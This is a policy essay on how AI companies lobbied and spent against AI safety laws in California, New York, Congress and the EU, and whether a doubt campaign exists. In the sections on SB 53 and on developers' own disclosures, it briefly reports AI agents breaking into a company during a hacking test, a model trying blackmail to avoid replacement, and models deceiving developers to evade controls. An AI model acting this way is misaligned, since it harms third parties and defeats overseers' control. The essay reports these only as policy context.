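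Kalla and Broockman compare studies that count only money spent with a police force that counts only robberies in which someone fires a gun, though most robbers never need to shoot. Suppose 100 legislators each have a 30% chance of sponsoring an AI safety bill, and one $8 million attack on a colleague lowers that to 20%. The expected number of sponsors falls from 30 to 20. If the attack made no difference to the colleague's race, a researcher who looked only at elections would conclude that the money had no effect.

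A legislator may avoid sponsoring a bill even if she thinks an attack is unlikely. If sponsoring it raises her chance of being attacked by 10 percentage points, and an attack would lower her chance of re-election by 20 points, then sponsoring the bill lowers her chance of re-election by two points. That is a small drop, but she could avoid it by sponsoring a bill on another subject.

Any such fear seems limited. New York enacted the RAISE Act in December 2025, four months after Leading the Future began, and state legislators introduced more than 1,000 AI bills in each of the last two sessions. After the November results, Alex Jacquez, who works for a progressive advocacy group, predicted that members of Congress would be "much more frightened" of angering voters than of the industry's spending, according to NDTV Profit. Guardrails Alliance and Public First could also frighten legislators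 who oppose regulation. None of this shows how many more bills there would have been without the threat.

The best available evidence would be a record of who sponsored AI bills before and after August 2025. Researchers could use it to compare members seeking re-election with members who are retiring. If sponsorship rose from 10% to 16% among those seeking re-election and from 10% to 24% among those retiring, the threat of political spending might account for the 8-point difference. Retiring members may have other reasons to behave differently, so it would help to check whether the same member becomes more willing to sponsor AI bills once the deadline for primary challengers has passed. Researchers could also compare senators who won full terms in 2026, and do not face voters again until 2032, with those who must face voters in 2028.

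Abandoned drafts would be more direct evidence, but congressional offices rarely publish them. Researchers could instead survey staff without requiring anyone to admit to fear. Half the staff would see four reasons for dropping a bill and report only how many had ever led them to drop one. The other half would see the same four plus fear of a super PAC. If the average answer were 1.9 in the first group and 2.2 in the second, the difference would imply that about 30% of staff had dropped a bill for that reason.

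Leading the Future's own records, such as a memo on which legislators it hoped to discourage, would be evidence of its intent, as the tobacco industry's files were. Researchers would still need the sponsorship records or the survey to find out whether it succeeded.

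## What opponents did to four AI laws

The successive drafts of a bill are better evidence of what its opponents achieved than election results, because they show which provisions disappeared and when. Such drafts exist for AI bills in California, New York, Congress and the European Union. Companies opposed the two state bills and parts of the European law. In Congress, many of them wanted a law that would override state rules, and their critics blocked it.

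### California's SB 1047 and SB 53

Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, introduced SB 1047 in February 2024, and both chambers had passed it by the end of August. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) covered AI models that took more than 10^26 operations and over $100 million of computing to train. Before training one, a developer would have needed a written safety plan and a way to shut the model down. The developer could not have released a model that posed an "unreasonable risk" of critical harm, such as mass casualties from a biological weapon or $500 million of damage from a cyberattack. From 2026, an outside auditor would have checked each developer every year.

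Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two pioneers of modern AI, supported the bill. According to Fortune (2024), its critics included the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, the start-up incubator Y Combinator, open-source groups and several eminent academics, including Fei-Fei Li of Stanford. Transformer's *Tech companies are trying to kill California's AI regulation bill* reports that Apple, Microsoft, Google, Meta, Amazon, OpenAI and Anthropic either lobbied against it or belonged to trade groups that did. Membership of a trade group is weak evidence of a company's own view, and Anthropic's view turned out to differ from that of the trade groups.

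Most of the opponents' arguments concerned the burden of the rules. Meta wrote that the bill would deter innovation, and Google wrote that it would make California one of the world's least favourable places to develop AI, according to Local News Matters (2024). OpenAI said that the federal government, not the states, should regulate AI safety. Mozilla, Hugging Face and EleutherAI, which all work on open-source software, complained that the bill's definitions were vague and that its computing thresholds would soon be obsolete (IAPP's *California awaits fate of legislature-approved AI safety bill*).

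Y Combinator promoted the widely repeated but misleading claim that developers could go to jail for failing to anticipate how people might misuse their software. The early drafts made it perjury to lie to the state in a safety certificate, but Brookings points out that perjury requires knowingly making a false statement, so an honest mistake would not have counted.

Wiener removed the perjury penalty anyway in August 2024. He also dropped a planned state agency, the Frontier Model Division, and changed the legal standard for developers (Los Angeles Times, 2024). The final text required developers to take "reasonable care" and kept a nine-member board, mainly to approve updates to the thresholds.

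Some of these changes came from Anthropic, according to TechRepublic's *Controversial California AI Law Moves Forward with Amendments from Anthropic*. In a July letter, Anthropic had told legislators that private companies lacked adequate incentives to manage the most serious risks. After the amendments, it told the governor that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs. The amendments did not satisfy the other opponents. The state chamber of commerce and its allies wrote in CalChamber's *Floor Alert* (2024) that "no amount of fine-tuning" could fix the bill.

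Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on September 29, 2024. In his veto message, Newsom (2024) accepted much of the case for a law. He wrote that California "cannot afford to wait for a major catastrophe" and disagreed with people who saw no problem to solve. Contrary to OpenAI's position, he thought a California-only approach might well be warranted if Congress did nothing. He objected that the bill singled out the largest models when a small, specialised one might be just as dangerous, and that it ignored whether anyone was using a model for something risky.

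That explanation fits badly with SB 53, which Newsom signed exactly a year later. SB 53 also applies only to models trained with more than 10^26 operations, and its requirements also don't depend on how customers use a model. It imposes most of its duties only on companies with over $500 million in revenue. Newsom may have changed his mind or had reasons he did not stress. Early in the veto message, he noted that California was home to 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies.

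### The expert report and the second bill

When he vetoed the bill, Newsom also asked outside experts to help the state write better rules. Their *California Report on Frontier AI Policy* came out in June 2025. Li was one of the group's three leaders, and Rishi Bommasani, the lead author of *A Path for Science- and Evidence-Based AI Policy*, was one of the report's main writers. The group took no position on any particular bill. It recommended disclosure, incident reporting, whistleblower protection and outside evaluation of models. It also argued that AI developers should have to disclose what they know, citing the tobacco and oil companies' silence about their own research.

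Wiener rebuilt SB 53 around these ideas. The table compares his two bills, using the enacted text in GovBuddy's *SB 53* (2025).

| Subject | SB 1047 (vetoed in 2024) | SB 53 (signed in 2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Who is covered | Developers of models that take over 10^26 operations and $100 million to train | Developers of models that take over 10^26 operations; most duties only above $500 million in revenue |
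| Safety plan | Must publish and follow one that shows reasonable care to avoid critical harm | Must publish and follow one that describes its approach to ten listed subjects |
| Dangerous models | No release if the risk is unreasonable | No ban |
| Shutdown | Must be able to shut down a model fully | No duty |
| Outside audit | Every year | None, but must disclose how far outsiders took part in risk assessments |
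| Risk reports to the state | Yearly statement of compliance | Summary, usually every three months, of risks from the company's own use of its models |
| Incident reports | Within 72 hours | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger |
| Largest fine | 10% of the model's computing cost, then 30% for repeat violations | $1 million per violation |
| Cloud companies | Must identify customers who rent enough computing to train a covered model | No duty |
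| Whistleblowers | Employees, contractors and some unpaid advisers | Employees who manage the risk of serious incidents |
| State body | New Board of Frontier Models | Existing Office of Emergency Services |

Most of the provisions that were dropped would have limited what a company could do or let an outsider check it. Those that survived mostly require disclosure, and the legislature acknowledged in SB 53's findings that the major developers already published safety plans voluntarily. SB 53 makes that practice compulsory, so a company can no longer quietly abandon it, and adds penalties for false statements.

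For a model that cost $500 million to train, SB 1047 would have allowed a fine of up to $50 million for a first violation, fifty times the maximum in SB 53, but only if the violation caused harm or an imminent threat to public safety. SB 53 also lets the state fine a developer for failing to publish its plan, so it is stricter than SB 1047 on paperwork offences, though weaker overall.

The change to incident reports may matter more than the fines. SB 1047 covered events that demonstrably raised the risk of critical harm, including the theft of a model's weights. SB 53 requires a developer to report a theft only if it leads to death or injury. But one of the four kinds of critical incident it defines, a model deceiving its developer to get round its controls, requires no injury, so the San Francisco Public Press (2026) goes slightly too far in describing the result as "post-disaster documentation".

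The two definitions could treat the Hugging Face break-in of July 2026 differently. OpenAI's agents attacked a real company, but nobody was hurt. SB 1047 would probably have required OpenAI to report the break-in if the agents' unrequested behaviour showed an increased risk of critical harm. Under SB 53, it counts only if the agents deceived OpenAI, materially raised the risk of a catastrophe, and did so outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour. Because the break-in began during a test of hacking ability, lawyers could dispute whether it meets the last condition.

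SB 53 had less opposition than SB 1047. Two trade groups, the Silicon Valley Leadership Group and the Chamber of Progress, opposed it in July 2025, according to the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee. Anthropic was the only major AI company to endorse it, and spent $200,000 on lobbying over it. The San Francisco Public Press reports that after technology lobbyists complained to Wiener, late amendments cut fines, narrowed whistleblower protections, relaxed reporting rules and removed a requirement for outside audits. The Senate gave final approval by 29 votes to 8.

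### What the two California bills show about cause

The state, the sponsor and the governor were the same for both bills, so they can't explain why the second was weaker. The remaining possible explanations are the veto, the expert report, another year of lobbying, and what people had learned about AI in the meantime.

The companies' objections are a more likely reason why the audits were dropped than the report by Newsom's experts. The report had named outside evaluation, whistleblower protection and public disclosure as key ways to make the industry more transparent. The findings in SB 53 list the last two but leave out outside evaluation. Nobody outside the legislature can confirm that the objections were the reason, because Wiener did not answer the newspaper's request for his correspondence with the industry and state law let officials withhold it.

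It is harder to tell whether the companies got the release ban removed. The experts had not recommended one, and after the veto Wiener had good reason to leave it out, whether or not a lobbyist asked him to. If Newsom vetoed SB 1047 because of the companies, they removed the ban indirectly, but if he vetoed it because he thought it was a poor bill, they only agreed with him. The CalChamber (2024) statement thanking him for the veto is consistent with both explanations.

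The veto delayed a California law on frontier AI by twelve months, which is short compared with the delays over tobacco or lead. The opponents had a larger effect on the law's content, because the version that passed required much less than the vetoed bill.

### New York's RAISE Act

New York's legislature started with a tougher bill. Assembly member Alex Bores and state senator Andrew Gounardes sponsored the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, which passed the Senate almost unanimously on June 12, 2025, according to IAPP. Like SB 1047, it banned releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm and gave companies 72 hours to report an incident (New York State Legislature, 2025). It did not require audits or a way to shut models down.

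It also covered some models made by "knowledge distillation", in which a developer trains a small model on the output of a large one. Without such a clause, a company can reproduce much of an expensive model's ability and stay under the computing threshold.

Two trade groups, NetChoice and the Chamber of Progress, asked Governor Kathy Hochul to veto New York's RAISE Act. Transformer's *An intense battle over the RAISE Act is entering its final stretch* reports that the Chamber of Progress told her the bill lacked "any demonstrated urgency to act at this scale today". The American Innovators Network, which Andreessen Horowitz backs, paid for online advertisements and sent New Yorkers text messages against the bill. Leading the Future called it part of a patchwork of state laws that would help China win the race for AI. Of the 79 letters legislators received, 73 supported the bill, and polls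 put public support at 84%.

Opponents lost in New York's legislature but had another chance to influence the bill when it went to the governor. The governor may take until the end of the year to act on a bill, and may sign it on condition that the legislature later passes changes, called chapter amendments. She and the sponsors negotiate these in private, so the final law can differ from the bill that both chambers passed.

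In early December, Hochul sent the sponsors a draft that crossed out the whole text of the RAISE Act and replaced it with the text of California's SB 53. Lapowsky described the draft in *New York’s governor is trying to turn the RAISE Act into an SB 53 copycat*, citing two people who had seen it, and Axios reported the same in *N.Y. Gov. Kathy Hochul proposes major changes to AI bill* (2025). The sponsors then bargained over the draft until Hochul signed the bill on December 19.

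| Provision | Bill passed in June 2025 | Hochul's proposal | Final law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test for a large developer | Over $100 million spent on training | Over $500 million in revenue | Over $500 million in revenue |
| Dangerous models | No release | No ban | No ban |
| Deadline for reporting an incident | 72 hours | 15 days | 72 hours |
| What counts as an incident | Includes events that only raise the risk of harm | Mostly events that have caused harm | Mostly events that have caused harm |
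| Largest fine | $10 million, then $30 million | $1 million | $1 million, then $3 million |
| Distilled models | Covered above $5 million of computing | No special rule | No special rule |

The sponsors recovered the 72-hour deadline and part of the fine for repeat violations. City & State's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs, but lawmakers still got some wins* (2025) reports that they also made companies describe "in detail" how they handle each risk, while California requires companies to describe only how they approach it. Their largest gain was a new office in the Department of Financial Services that can write further rules, and California has no such office. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California Law* notes that New York left out California's whistleblower protection.

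The revenue test reduces the duties of young companies with few sales. The June bill would have applied in full to a start-up that had raised $2 billion from investors and spent $300 million on training but sold almost nothing. Under the final law, that start-up must publish basic facts about its model and report serious incidents, but it doesn't need a safety plan. For a company that takes in $20 billion a year, the new maximum fine for a first violation equals about 26 minutes of revenue.

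The original law would have taken effect in March 2026, 90 days after Hochul signed it. The amendment, which she signed on March 27 according to the AI Law Wiki (2026), moved the date to January 2027. This delayed New York's law by about nine months, on top of the six months the bill had waited for her signature.

### Who asked Hochul for the changes

Tech:NYC, which represents technology companies in the city, publicly asked for changes to the bill. Its president, Julie Samuels, said that if New York adopted a framework like California's, "we've just created a national standard" (Route Fifty, *Hochul and legislative leaders play game of chicken with AI regulations*, 2025). The group welcomed the result on the day Hochul signed the bill. Gounardes told the San Francisco Public Press that he had felt "a lot of pressure" from venture capitalists during the negotiations, and that the governor's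 office had insisted on California's approach. Lawyers writing in the New York Law Journal (2025) also say the companies led Hochul to temper the bill.

The evidence that she acted for money is much weaker. Dayen, editor of *The American Prospect*, reports that Tech:NYC and Ron Conway, an investor who backed Leading the Future, had recently held fundraisers for her. But supporters of the bill, including Bores, had also hosted one, which raised about $250,000. Her spokesperson said donations do not affect her decisions. One of Lapowsky's sources suggested that Leading the Future's attacks on Bores had scared her. That is possible, but the source was guessing and disliked the outcome.

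Hochul also had her own reasons to prefer California's text. Companies would have one set of rules to follow, and the federal government might find it harder to override two large states with the same law. If the same unnamed sources are right, she was not simply passing on Tech:NYC's requests, because her proposal went further than the group wanted and replaced some original wording it had preferred.

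This case is still stronger evidence of industry influence than California's. The legislature had passed a complete text with almost no dissent, an industry group asked for a particular replacement, and the governor proposed nearly that replacement within months. Slow procedure can't explain why the release ban disappeared. The case does not show whether Hochul would have vetoed the original if the sponsors, Gounardes and Bores, had refused to bargain. They evidently thought she might, and settled.

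### The attempt to override state AI laws

In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a budget bill with a clause that would have stopped states from enforcing most AI laws for ten years, without putting federal safety rules in their place. Supporters chose this type of budget bill because the Senate can pass it by a simple majority, instead of the 60 votes most bills need to end debate. Such a bill may contain only measures that affect federal money, so Senator Ted Cruz tied the clause to broadband grants.

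The *Financial Times* reported in June that lobbyists for Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta were urging the Senate to keep the moratorium. They argued that fifty sets of rules would slow American companies and help China. The moratorium's opponents included 40 state attorneys general from both parties, 17 Republican governors, child safety groups and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. They replied that Congress was about to remove the only rules that existed.

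Marsha Blackburn, a Republican from Tennessee, negotiated a five-year version of the moratorium with Cruz, with exceptions for laws that protect children and musicians. She then abandoned it because she thought the exceptions were too weak. On July 1 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to take the moratorium out of the bill.

The vote makes the opposition to the clause look larger than it was. Once the compromise had collapsed, even Cruz voted to remove the clause, since senators had nothing to gain by defending a measure that was going to lose and was unpopular with their voters. The 47 senators in the Democratic caucus needed only four Republicans to defeat it, so the real margin may have been a handful of votes.

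Supporters of preemption tried again in the autumn, when House leaders looked for a way to add it to the annual defence bill, but that also failed. With no preemption law passed, President Trump signed Executive Order 14365 on December 11 to put pressure on the states. It directed the Justice Department to set up a task force to sue states over their AI laws, and the Commerce Department to list the state laws it considered too burdensome. States with listed laws could also lose some broadband money.

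In March 2026 the White House sent Congress recommendations for a law that would override state AI rules, with exceptions such as those on child safety. In June, the Great American AI Act proposed overriding state rules for three years. Congress had passed none of these proposals by December 2026, about a year and a half after the House first voted for a moratorium. Supporters had steadily reduced their demands, from a ten-year moratorium with nothing in return to a three-year one combined with federal safety rules.

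Some of the richest companies in the world, with the president's help, failed several times to pass the measure they wanted. This counts against the view that the side with more money gets the law it wants. The companies were trying to change existing policy, which is usually harder than keeping it. Their opponents had less money but included governors and attorneys general, and a senator from the same state and party will usually listen to them without a donation.

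The lobbying may still have had some effect. A bill containing a ten-year ban on enforcing state AI laws passed the House by a single vote. Marjorie Taylor Greene, one of the Republicans who voted for it, said afterwards that she hadn't known the clause was there and would have opposed the bill if she had. Access to party leaders can help lobbyists get an obscure clause like this into a bill of about a thousand pages.

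The threat of preemption may also have changed what states did. Hochul proposed her rewrite in the same week that Trump announced his order, and signed the bill eight days after he issued it (Levi, Cruz Melendez and colleagues, *New York Enacts AI Transparency Law*, 2026). In Utah, HB 286 died after the White House wrote to the state Senate. But Hochul said she was acting because Washington had failed to, and nobody has shown that the order made her weaken the bill. If it did, the threat of preemption gave the companies part of what they wanted, even though the measure itself never passed.

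### Lobbying over the EU AI Act in 2023

In June 2023 the European Parliament voted for binding rules on the makers of general-purpose models. Companies had begun lobbying before the vote. According to a June 2023 report in *Time* magazine, OpenAI told European officials in 2022 that its GPT-3 model was not in itself high-risk and so should not come under the AI Act's strictest rules. After the vote, more than 150 executives of European companies, including Siemens and Airbus, signed an open letter saying that Parliament's text would damage Europe's competitiveness.

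Corporate Europe Observatory, which campaigns against business influence in Brussels, counted 97 meetings on AI between senior Commission officials and outsiders in 2023, 84 of them with companies or trade associations. The count shows who had access, although officials writing rules for an industry will naturally talk to it often.

The most serious threat came in November 2023, when the governments of France, Germany and Italy proposed that the makers of these models follow codes of conduct instead of binding rules, with no penalties at first. Two start-ups, Mistral in France and Aleph Alpha in Germany, had argued that strict duties would leave the market to American companies. Mistral's advisers included Cédric O, a former French minister for digital affairs.

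France, Germany and Italy have about 47% of the EU's population. They needed only one more country, however small, to block the Act in the Council. That gave them far more influence than any company could have had alone, which is why Mistral's access to the French government mattered.

They got part of what they asked for. In December 2023 negotiators kept binding duties for all makers of general-purpose models but made most of those duties light, such as documenting the model and summarising its training data. Heavier duties on testing and incident reporting apply to the most capable models, and the Act presumes that a model is in this group if training it took more than 10^25 operations. Most open-source models below that level are exempt from much of the paperwork. A company can show that it complies by following a code of practice. This resembles the three governments' idea, except that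 the code is backed by legal duties.

The lobbying therefore softened the rules but did not remove them. It is less clear that the lobbying delayed them. The three governments' proposal made the last weeks of negotiation harder, but the institutions still reached a deal by the end of the year. The companies also ended up worse off overall than under the Commission's 2021 draft, which had no dedicated rules for general-purpose models.

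### The Omnibus and delay after enactment

A law with staged starting dates gives its opponents more time to seek changes. The AI Act's rules for high-risk uses were due to apply on August 2, 2026. In July 2025 more than 40 European companies, including Airbus and Mistral, asked for a two-year pause. A Commission spokesman replied that there would be "no stop the clock" and no grace period. Four and a half months later, the Commission proposed postponing the rules in a package of amendments called the Digital Omnibus.

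The amending law took effect on July 27, 2026, six days before the duties would have begun. It delayed the rules for most high-risk uses by 16 months, to December 2, 2027. For AI built into products that already have their own safety rules, such as lifts and medical devices, the delay was a year, to August 2, 2028. The main high-risk duties are now due to begin about six years and seven months after the Commission first proposed the law in April 2021, up from about five years and three months.

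The Commission's main reason for the delay was that the technical standards were not ready. The Act requires in general terms that high-risk systems be accurate, robust and open to human oversight, and leaves the details to the European standards bodies, which missed their 2025 deadline. Many member states had also failed to name the authorities that would enforce the rules. The Commission argued that without a delay, companies would face heavy costs to comply with duties nobody had yet defined. It also presented the delay as part of a wider effort to make Europe more competitive.

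A coalition of 127 civil society groups called the Omnibus the biggest rollback of digital rights in the EU's history. They blamed pressure from large technology companies and from the Trump administration, which had attacked European digital rules as unfair to American business. Some critics also pointed out that companies supply many of the experts who write the standards, so the industry was partly responsible for the late standards that were used to justify the delay. Nobody has shown that these experts worked slowly on purpose.

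The timing of the rules for general-purpose models supports the Commission's account. The code of practice for these models was also late, and the companies asked for those duties to be delayed too. But the code came out in July 2025, and the Commission kept the August starting date. Dates slipped only where the guidance was missing. If pressure from companies were the whole explanation, the rules for general-purpose models should have slipped as well, because the companies that make them had the most money to spend on lobbying.

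But late standards can't explain everything. The Commission knew by July 2025 that they were late, and it still refused a pause. Between then and November, the companies and the American government kept pressing for one, and the deadline drew closer with no standards in place. Both gave the Commission reason to delay, and the published documents don't show how much each mattered.

The postponement also needed a majority in Parliament and in the Council, so this time the companies had to win at each stage. That was easier than usual because even legislators who supported the Act had a reason to vote for the delay. Without it, companies would have had to obey rules in August that no standard explained and that, in some countries, no authority could enforce. Opponents who can't stop a law can therefore still benefit when preparations for it fall behind. If the standards are finished by 2027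 and companies still ask for more time, the Commission's explanation for the first delay will look weaker.

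## Whether there is a doubt campaign about AI risk

The companies that fought AI bills in California, New York and Brussels mostly complained about cost, vague definitions and which government should write the rules. Those complaints are ordinary lobbying, but critics often also accuse the AI industry of running a doubt campaign, which would mean paying to make the evidence of harm look weaker than the industry has reason to believe it is.

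Four tests help separate such a campaign from honest disagreement: whether the sponsors' private findings contradict their public claims, whether they hide their funding, whether they attack the evidence of harm as well as the bill, and whether they repeat a claim after it has been shown to be false. The tobacco industry met all four. It publicly disputed evidence that its own chemist had found persuasive, worked through a front group, attacked the studies, and kept denying the harm for decades after the Surgeon General's report.

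Private knowledge of the risk is the strongest evidence of a doubt campaign, because it is very hard to explain innocently. Keeping donations quiet, criticising studies and repeating mistakes are weaker evidence, since honest people do these things too.

### What developers admit about their own models

Leading AI developers publish evidence that their own models could be dangerous, whereas cigarette companies published nothing comparable about their own brands. In May 2025 Anthropic reported that in a test its model Claude Opus 4 had often tried blackmail after reading a fictional company's emails, which showed that an engineer was about to replace the model and was having an affair. OpenAI disclosed its agents' part in the Hugging Face break-in, and several companies have admitted that their models might help a novice to make a biological weapon.

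This doesn't clear everyone. Companies choose what to publish, and they can report one danger frankly while staying silent about another. Some of the biggest spenders against AI rules are also investors, not developers. Andreessen Horowitz, for example, may have no test results of its own to hide, so the private-knowledge test is hard to apply to it. Greg Brockman is president of a company that publishes its models' dangers, and he is also a major donor to Leading the Future, which wants light rules. These roles don't necessarily conflict, because a person can think a hazard is real and still prefer light federal rules to strict state ones. They would plainly conflict only if Leading the Future told voters that AI was safe.

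In 2018, Seth Baum, who directs a think tank called the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, looked for early signs of a doubt campaign. His *October Newsletter* introduced two papers on superintelligence, meaning AI much smarter than people. The first distinguishes scepticism meant to improve understanding from scepticism with another aim, such as protecting profits, though one statement can do both. He found hints of the second, political kind but no campaign. The sceptics were not buying advertisements, and most argued politely in journals. Of 45 projects trying to build artificial general intelligence, only two dismissed the risks.

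Baum also described how AI researchers who remembered past funding cuts might play down superintelligence to protect the field's reputation, a motive that has little to do with company profits. Researchers had made grand promises in the 1960s and lost funding when they failed to deliver, most famously in Britain after a critical government report in 1973. The second paper favours stopping misinformation before it spreads, because psychologists have found that it is hard to correct afterwards.

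His main worry was that AI companies would copy ExxonMobil, whose scientists confirmed climate change while the company disputed it in advertisements. The leading laboratories have done nearly the opposite, and their chief executives are among the loudest in warning about AI. But far more money is at stake than in 2018, and an executive who warns about AI in general may still play down a fault in his own product.

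### Who pays, and who admits it

*A Path for Science- and Evidence-Based AI Policy* is a weak example of hidden funding. Five signatories left out their company ties, but anyone could look up who co-founded the companies that Casper and colleagues name, such as World Labs and Databricks, and nobody has shown that any of these companies paid for the article.

Build American AI, the nonprofit arm of Leading the Future, comes closer to hiding its backers. Viewers can find out that the group belongs to the network, but not who paid for its advertisements. R.J. Reynolds hid more when it set up Get Government Off Our Back, because it concealed its connection to the group entirely. HR NEWS also relays a report that Perplexity, an AI search company, gave Leading the Future $100,000 through a separate entity.

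Supporters of regulation use the same legal form. About half of the money Public First Action has raised came from donors other than Anthropic, and the group generally does not have to name them. HR NEWS reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, personally gave $1 million to the wider effort.

Hidden money is therefore a poor guide to which side is being dishonest. Donors also have reasons for secrecy that have nothing to do with the evidence about AI risk. Brockman cancelled a gift after many of his employees objected, and another executive might prefer to give where employees can't see. The content of the advertisements matters more than the secrecy. If an anonymous donor pays for a message about conflicting state laws, voters know less about who wants the law, but nobody has misled them about whether AI is dangerous.

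### Arguments about the bill and arguments about the danger

Most opponents of AI laws don't dispute the danger. *Big AI's Regulatory Capture*, a paper from AIAL, a research group in Dublin, classifies material from 100 articles published around the final negotiations on the EU's AI Act and the AI summits in Britain, South Korea and France. It identifies 249 cases that fit patterns of regulatory capture. Claims that regulation stifles innovation or amounts to red tape were among the most common. A company can make either claim without saying that its product is safe. Classifying these claims as capture assumes that they are wrong or self-serving, which isn't always true.

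The argument about China works in a similar way. In *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, Abiri (2025) uses the term "Regulation Sacrifice" for the belief that a country becomes safer by dropping AI safeguards to win a race. He agrees that AI raises real national security problems, but thinks they call for stronger rules. He may well be right. But people who fear that China will get powerful AI first already accept that AI is powerful, so their argument fits poorly with a campaign to make the hazard look small.

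A few opponents have attacked the evidence directly, and Casper and colleagues quote three of them. Zoe Lofgren and her colleagues wrote in their 2024 letter against California's SB 1047 that there was "little scientific evidence" of advanced models causing mass casualties. Martin Casado of Andreessen Horowitz wrote that talk of marginal risk was still mostly about "research questions and hypotheticals". Jacob Helberg, then an adviser at a Stanford centre on geopolitics, said of AI discrimination that there had been no "massive evidence" of it.

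Lofgren and Casado described a real gap in the evidence at the time. Helberg's claim is harder to defend, because the *International AI Safety Report* of January 2025 listed biased decisions among the established harms. Even so, he qualified his claim with the word "massive", and no document shows that he privately believed otherwise. All three also spoke under their own names.

### The Senate hearings of 2023 and 2024

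Industry witnesses at the Senate's early hearings on AI made little effort to deny the risks. At the first, in May 2023, Sam Altman of OpenAI said his worst fear was that the industry would "cause significant harm to the world". Leach (2026), in *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI*, studied all six hearings that a Judiciary subcommittee held on AI oversight in that Congress, about 15 hours of testimony. She grouped the witnesses' and senators' statements by theme and looked for shared assumptions.

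Leach found three claims. The first was that AI would bring enormous benefits. Altman said OpenAI hoped its tools would one day help cure cancer, and added that its current systems could not. Two months later the subcommittee's chairman, Richard Blumenthal, listed curing cancer among AI's "enormously productive uses", without Altman's caveat. The second was that nobody could stop AI. William Dally, Nvidia's chief scientist, said the genie was already out of the bottle, and Senator Cory Booker used the same image. The third, which Leach calls AI nationalism, was that American companies had to lead because their technology would carry American values.

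On Leach's account, the companies didn't need to cast doubt on the danger, because a senator who thinks a pause is impossible has no reason to weigh the evidence for one. Blumenthal said of a pause, "I don't think it's going to happen." A legislature could plausibly lose time this way. But Leach doesn't report how often each theme came up, and the senators might have held these views before any executive testified. Blumenthal was also pressing for a vote on an AI bill by September 2026, so whatever views he picked up in 2023 did not permanently turn him against legislation.

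The witnesses were also more mixed than Leach suggests when she says they "overwhelmingly represent the technology industry". She counts ten of sixteen participants as industry in one passage but gives the total as 21 in another, so the share could be between 48% and 63%. Her table classes Yoshua Bengio and Gary Marcus as partly industry, though both are academics known for criticising how companies build AI.

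### What companies cite when they write to regulators

Federal agencies considering a rule usually have to invite written comments from the public, which gives researchers a large collection of signed arguments to compare. In *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation*, Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026) collected the comments on 40 federal dockets (public files for proposed rules or requests for information) about AI. They included only dockets to which the government later responded. After they removed mass mailings and more than 10,000 comments of under two pages, 2,664 comments remained.

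They then used a language model to extract every source each comment cited, and checked its output against comments they had marked up by hand. Longer comments cite more sources, so they compared the groups at equal length. The last column below applies their ratios to a comment of typical length, in which they estimate a business would cite about four sources.

| Who wrote the comment | Sources cited, relative to a business | Expected sources in a typical comment |
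|---|---|---|
| University | 2.4 times | 9.6 |
| Civil society group | 2.3 times | 9.3 |
| Government body | 2.2 times | 8.6 |
| Trade association or coalition | 1.7 times | 6.7 |
| Business | – | 4.0 |
| Individual | 0.6 times | 2.5 |

The gap was widest for research articles, which universities cited at about eight times the rate of businesses. Businesses mostly cited websites. Trade associations cited no more research than businesses did, but over three times as many legal sources. Tran and colleagues suggest a division of labour, in which companies describe their experience and their associations make the legal case.

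Some scholars fear that companies will overwhelm regulators with technical material that nobody else can check. Tran and colleagues found little sign that companies do this through comments alone. They add that businesses cited so little evidence that it is hard to reconcile with the industry's calls for evidence-based policy, and that those calls may be a delaying tactic. The inference is weak, because they did not check whether the businesses that cited little were the ones that called for more evidence. A company explaining how its own product works may also have nothing to cite.

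Businesses did not rely on their own research more than other commenters did, although Tran and colleagues had expected them to, as food companies had in an earlier study. Thirty-eight organisations produced 55% of all citations to a commenter's own work, including 13 civil society groups and ten businesses. Of the research articles that businesses cited from their own work, 64% were preprints, which had not yet passed peer review, compared with 38.5% for universities. Tran and colleagues treat that result as a lead for further work.

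None of this can show a doubt campaign or rule one out. The study did not record whether a comment was for or against a rule, or whether the writer cited a source to support it or to attack it. Tran and colleagues mention a 2017 study of tobacco rules that sorted comments by position and found that opponents relied more on sources with conflicts of interest and on work without peer review. It is not yet known whether opponents of AI rules do the same. Comments are also only one channel. Companies lobby in private, testify, talk to reporters and pay for research, and a sponsor who wanted to stay hidden would be unlikely to file a signed letter in a public docket.

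### Claims that people repeat after a correction

The best-known false claim in debates about AI is that SB 1047 could have sent developers to jail for honest mistakes. The bill's sponsor, Scott Wiener, publicly rejected the claim in July 2024. An organisation that repeated it after that would have had little excuse for doing so.

But the claim was about a bill, and a person could believe it and still think AI was extremely dangerous. The claim would help show that opponents were careless or dishonest about the law, but not that they hid the dangers of AI.

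The test is harder to apply to claims about the danger itself, because on the gravest risks there has been no correction for opponents to ignore. The experts behind the international reports still disagree about loss of control, so someone who doubts that risk is taking one side of an open dispute. The reports are firm about scams, fake intimate images and biased decisions, so an opponent who kept denying those harms would come much closer to meeting the test.

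### Influence without denial

Companies can also delay a law while agreeing that the danger is real. Wei, Ezell and colleagues, in *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?*, interviewed 17 sets of experts on AI policy in January and February 2024, including current and former congressional staff, academics and people at think tanks. In 15 interviews, the experts said companies influenced which questions policymakers took up. They mentioned direct advocacy in 13, influence over academics in ten and influence over the media in seven. In nine, they described companies managing the information that reached officials, which is the closest of these to casting doubt.

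Most of the experts worried that industry influence would produce weak rules or none, rather than the strict rules that economists such as George Stigler had expected established companies to want. Yet most did not think industry had already captured American AI policy. Wei and colleagues did not interview anyone who then worked for a developer of general-purpose AI, and they showed each expert a list of possible methods before asking which ones mattered. The answers therefore show what well-placed outsiders suspected in early 2024, a year and a half before Leading the Future existed.

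Yew and Judge (2025), in *Anti-Regulatory AI*, go further and argue that safety work can itself keep binding rules away. They borrow the legal scholar Tim Wu's 2003 distinction between lobbying to change a law and using technology to avoid it. For instance, a company might train a model on synthetic data, which a computer generates to resemble real records, and then argue that privacy law no longer applies. Yew and Judge add that technology can also help change the law.

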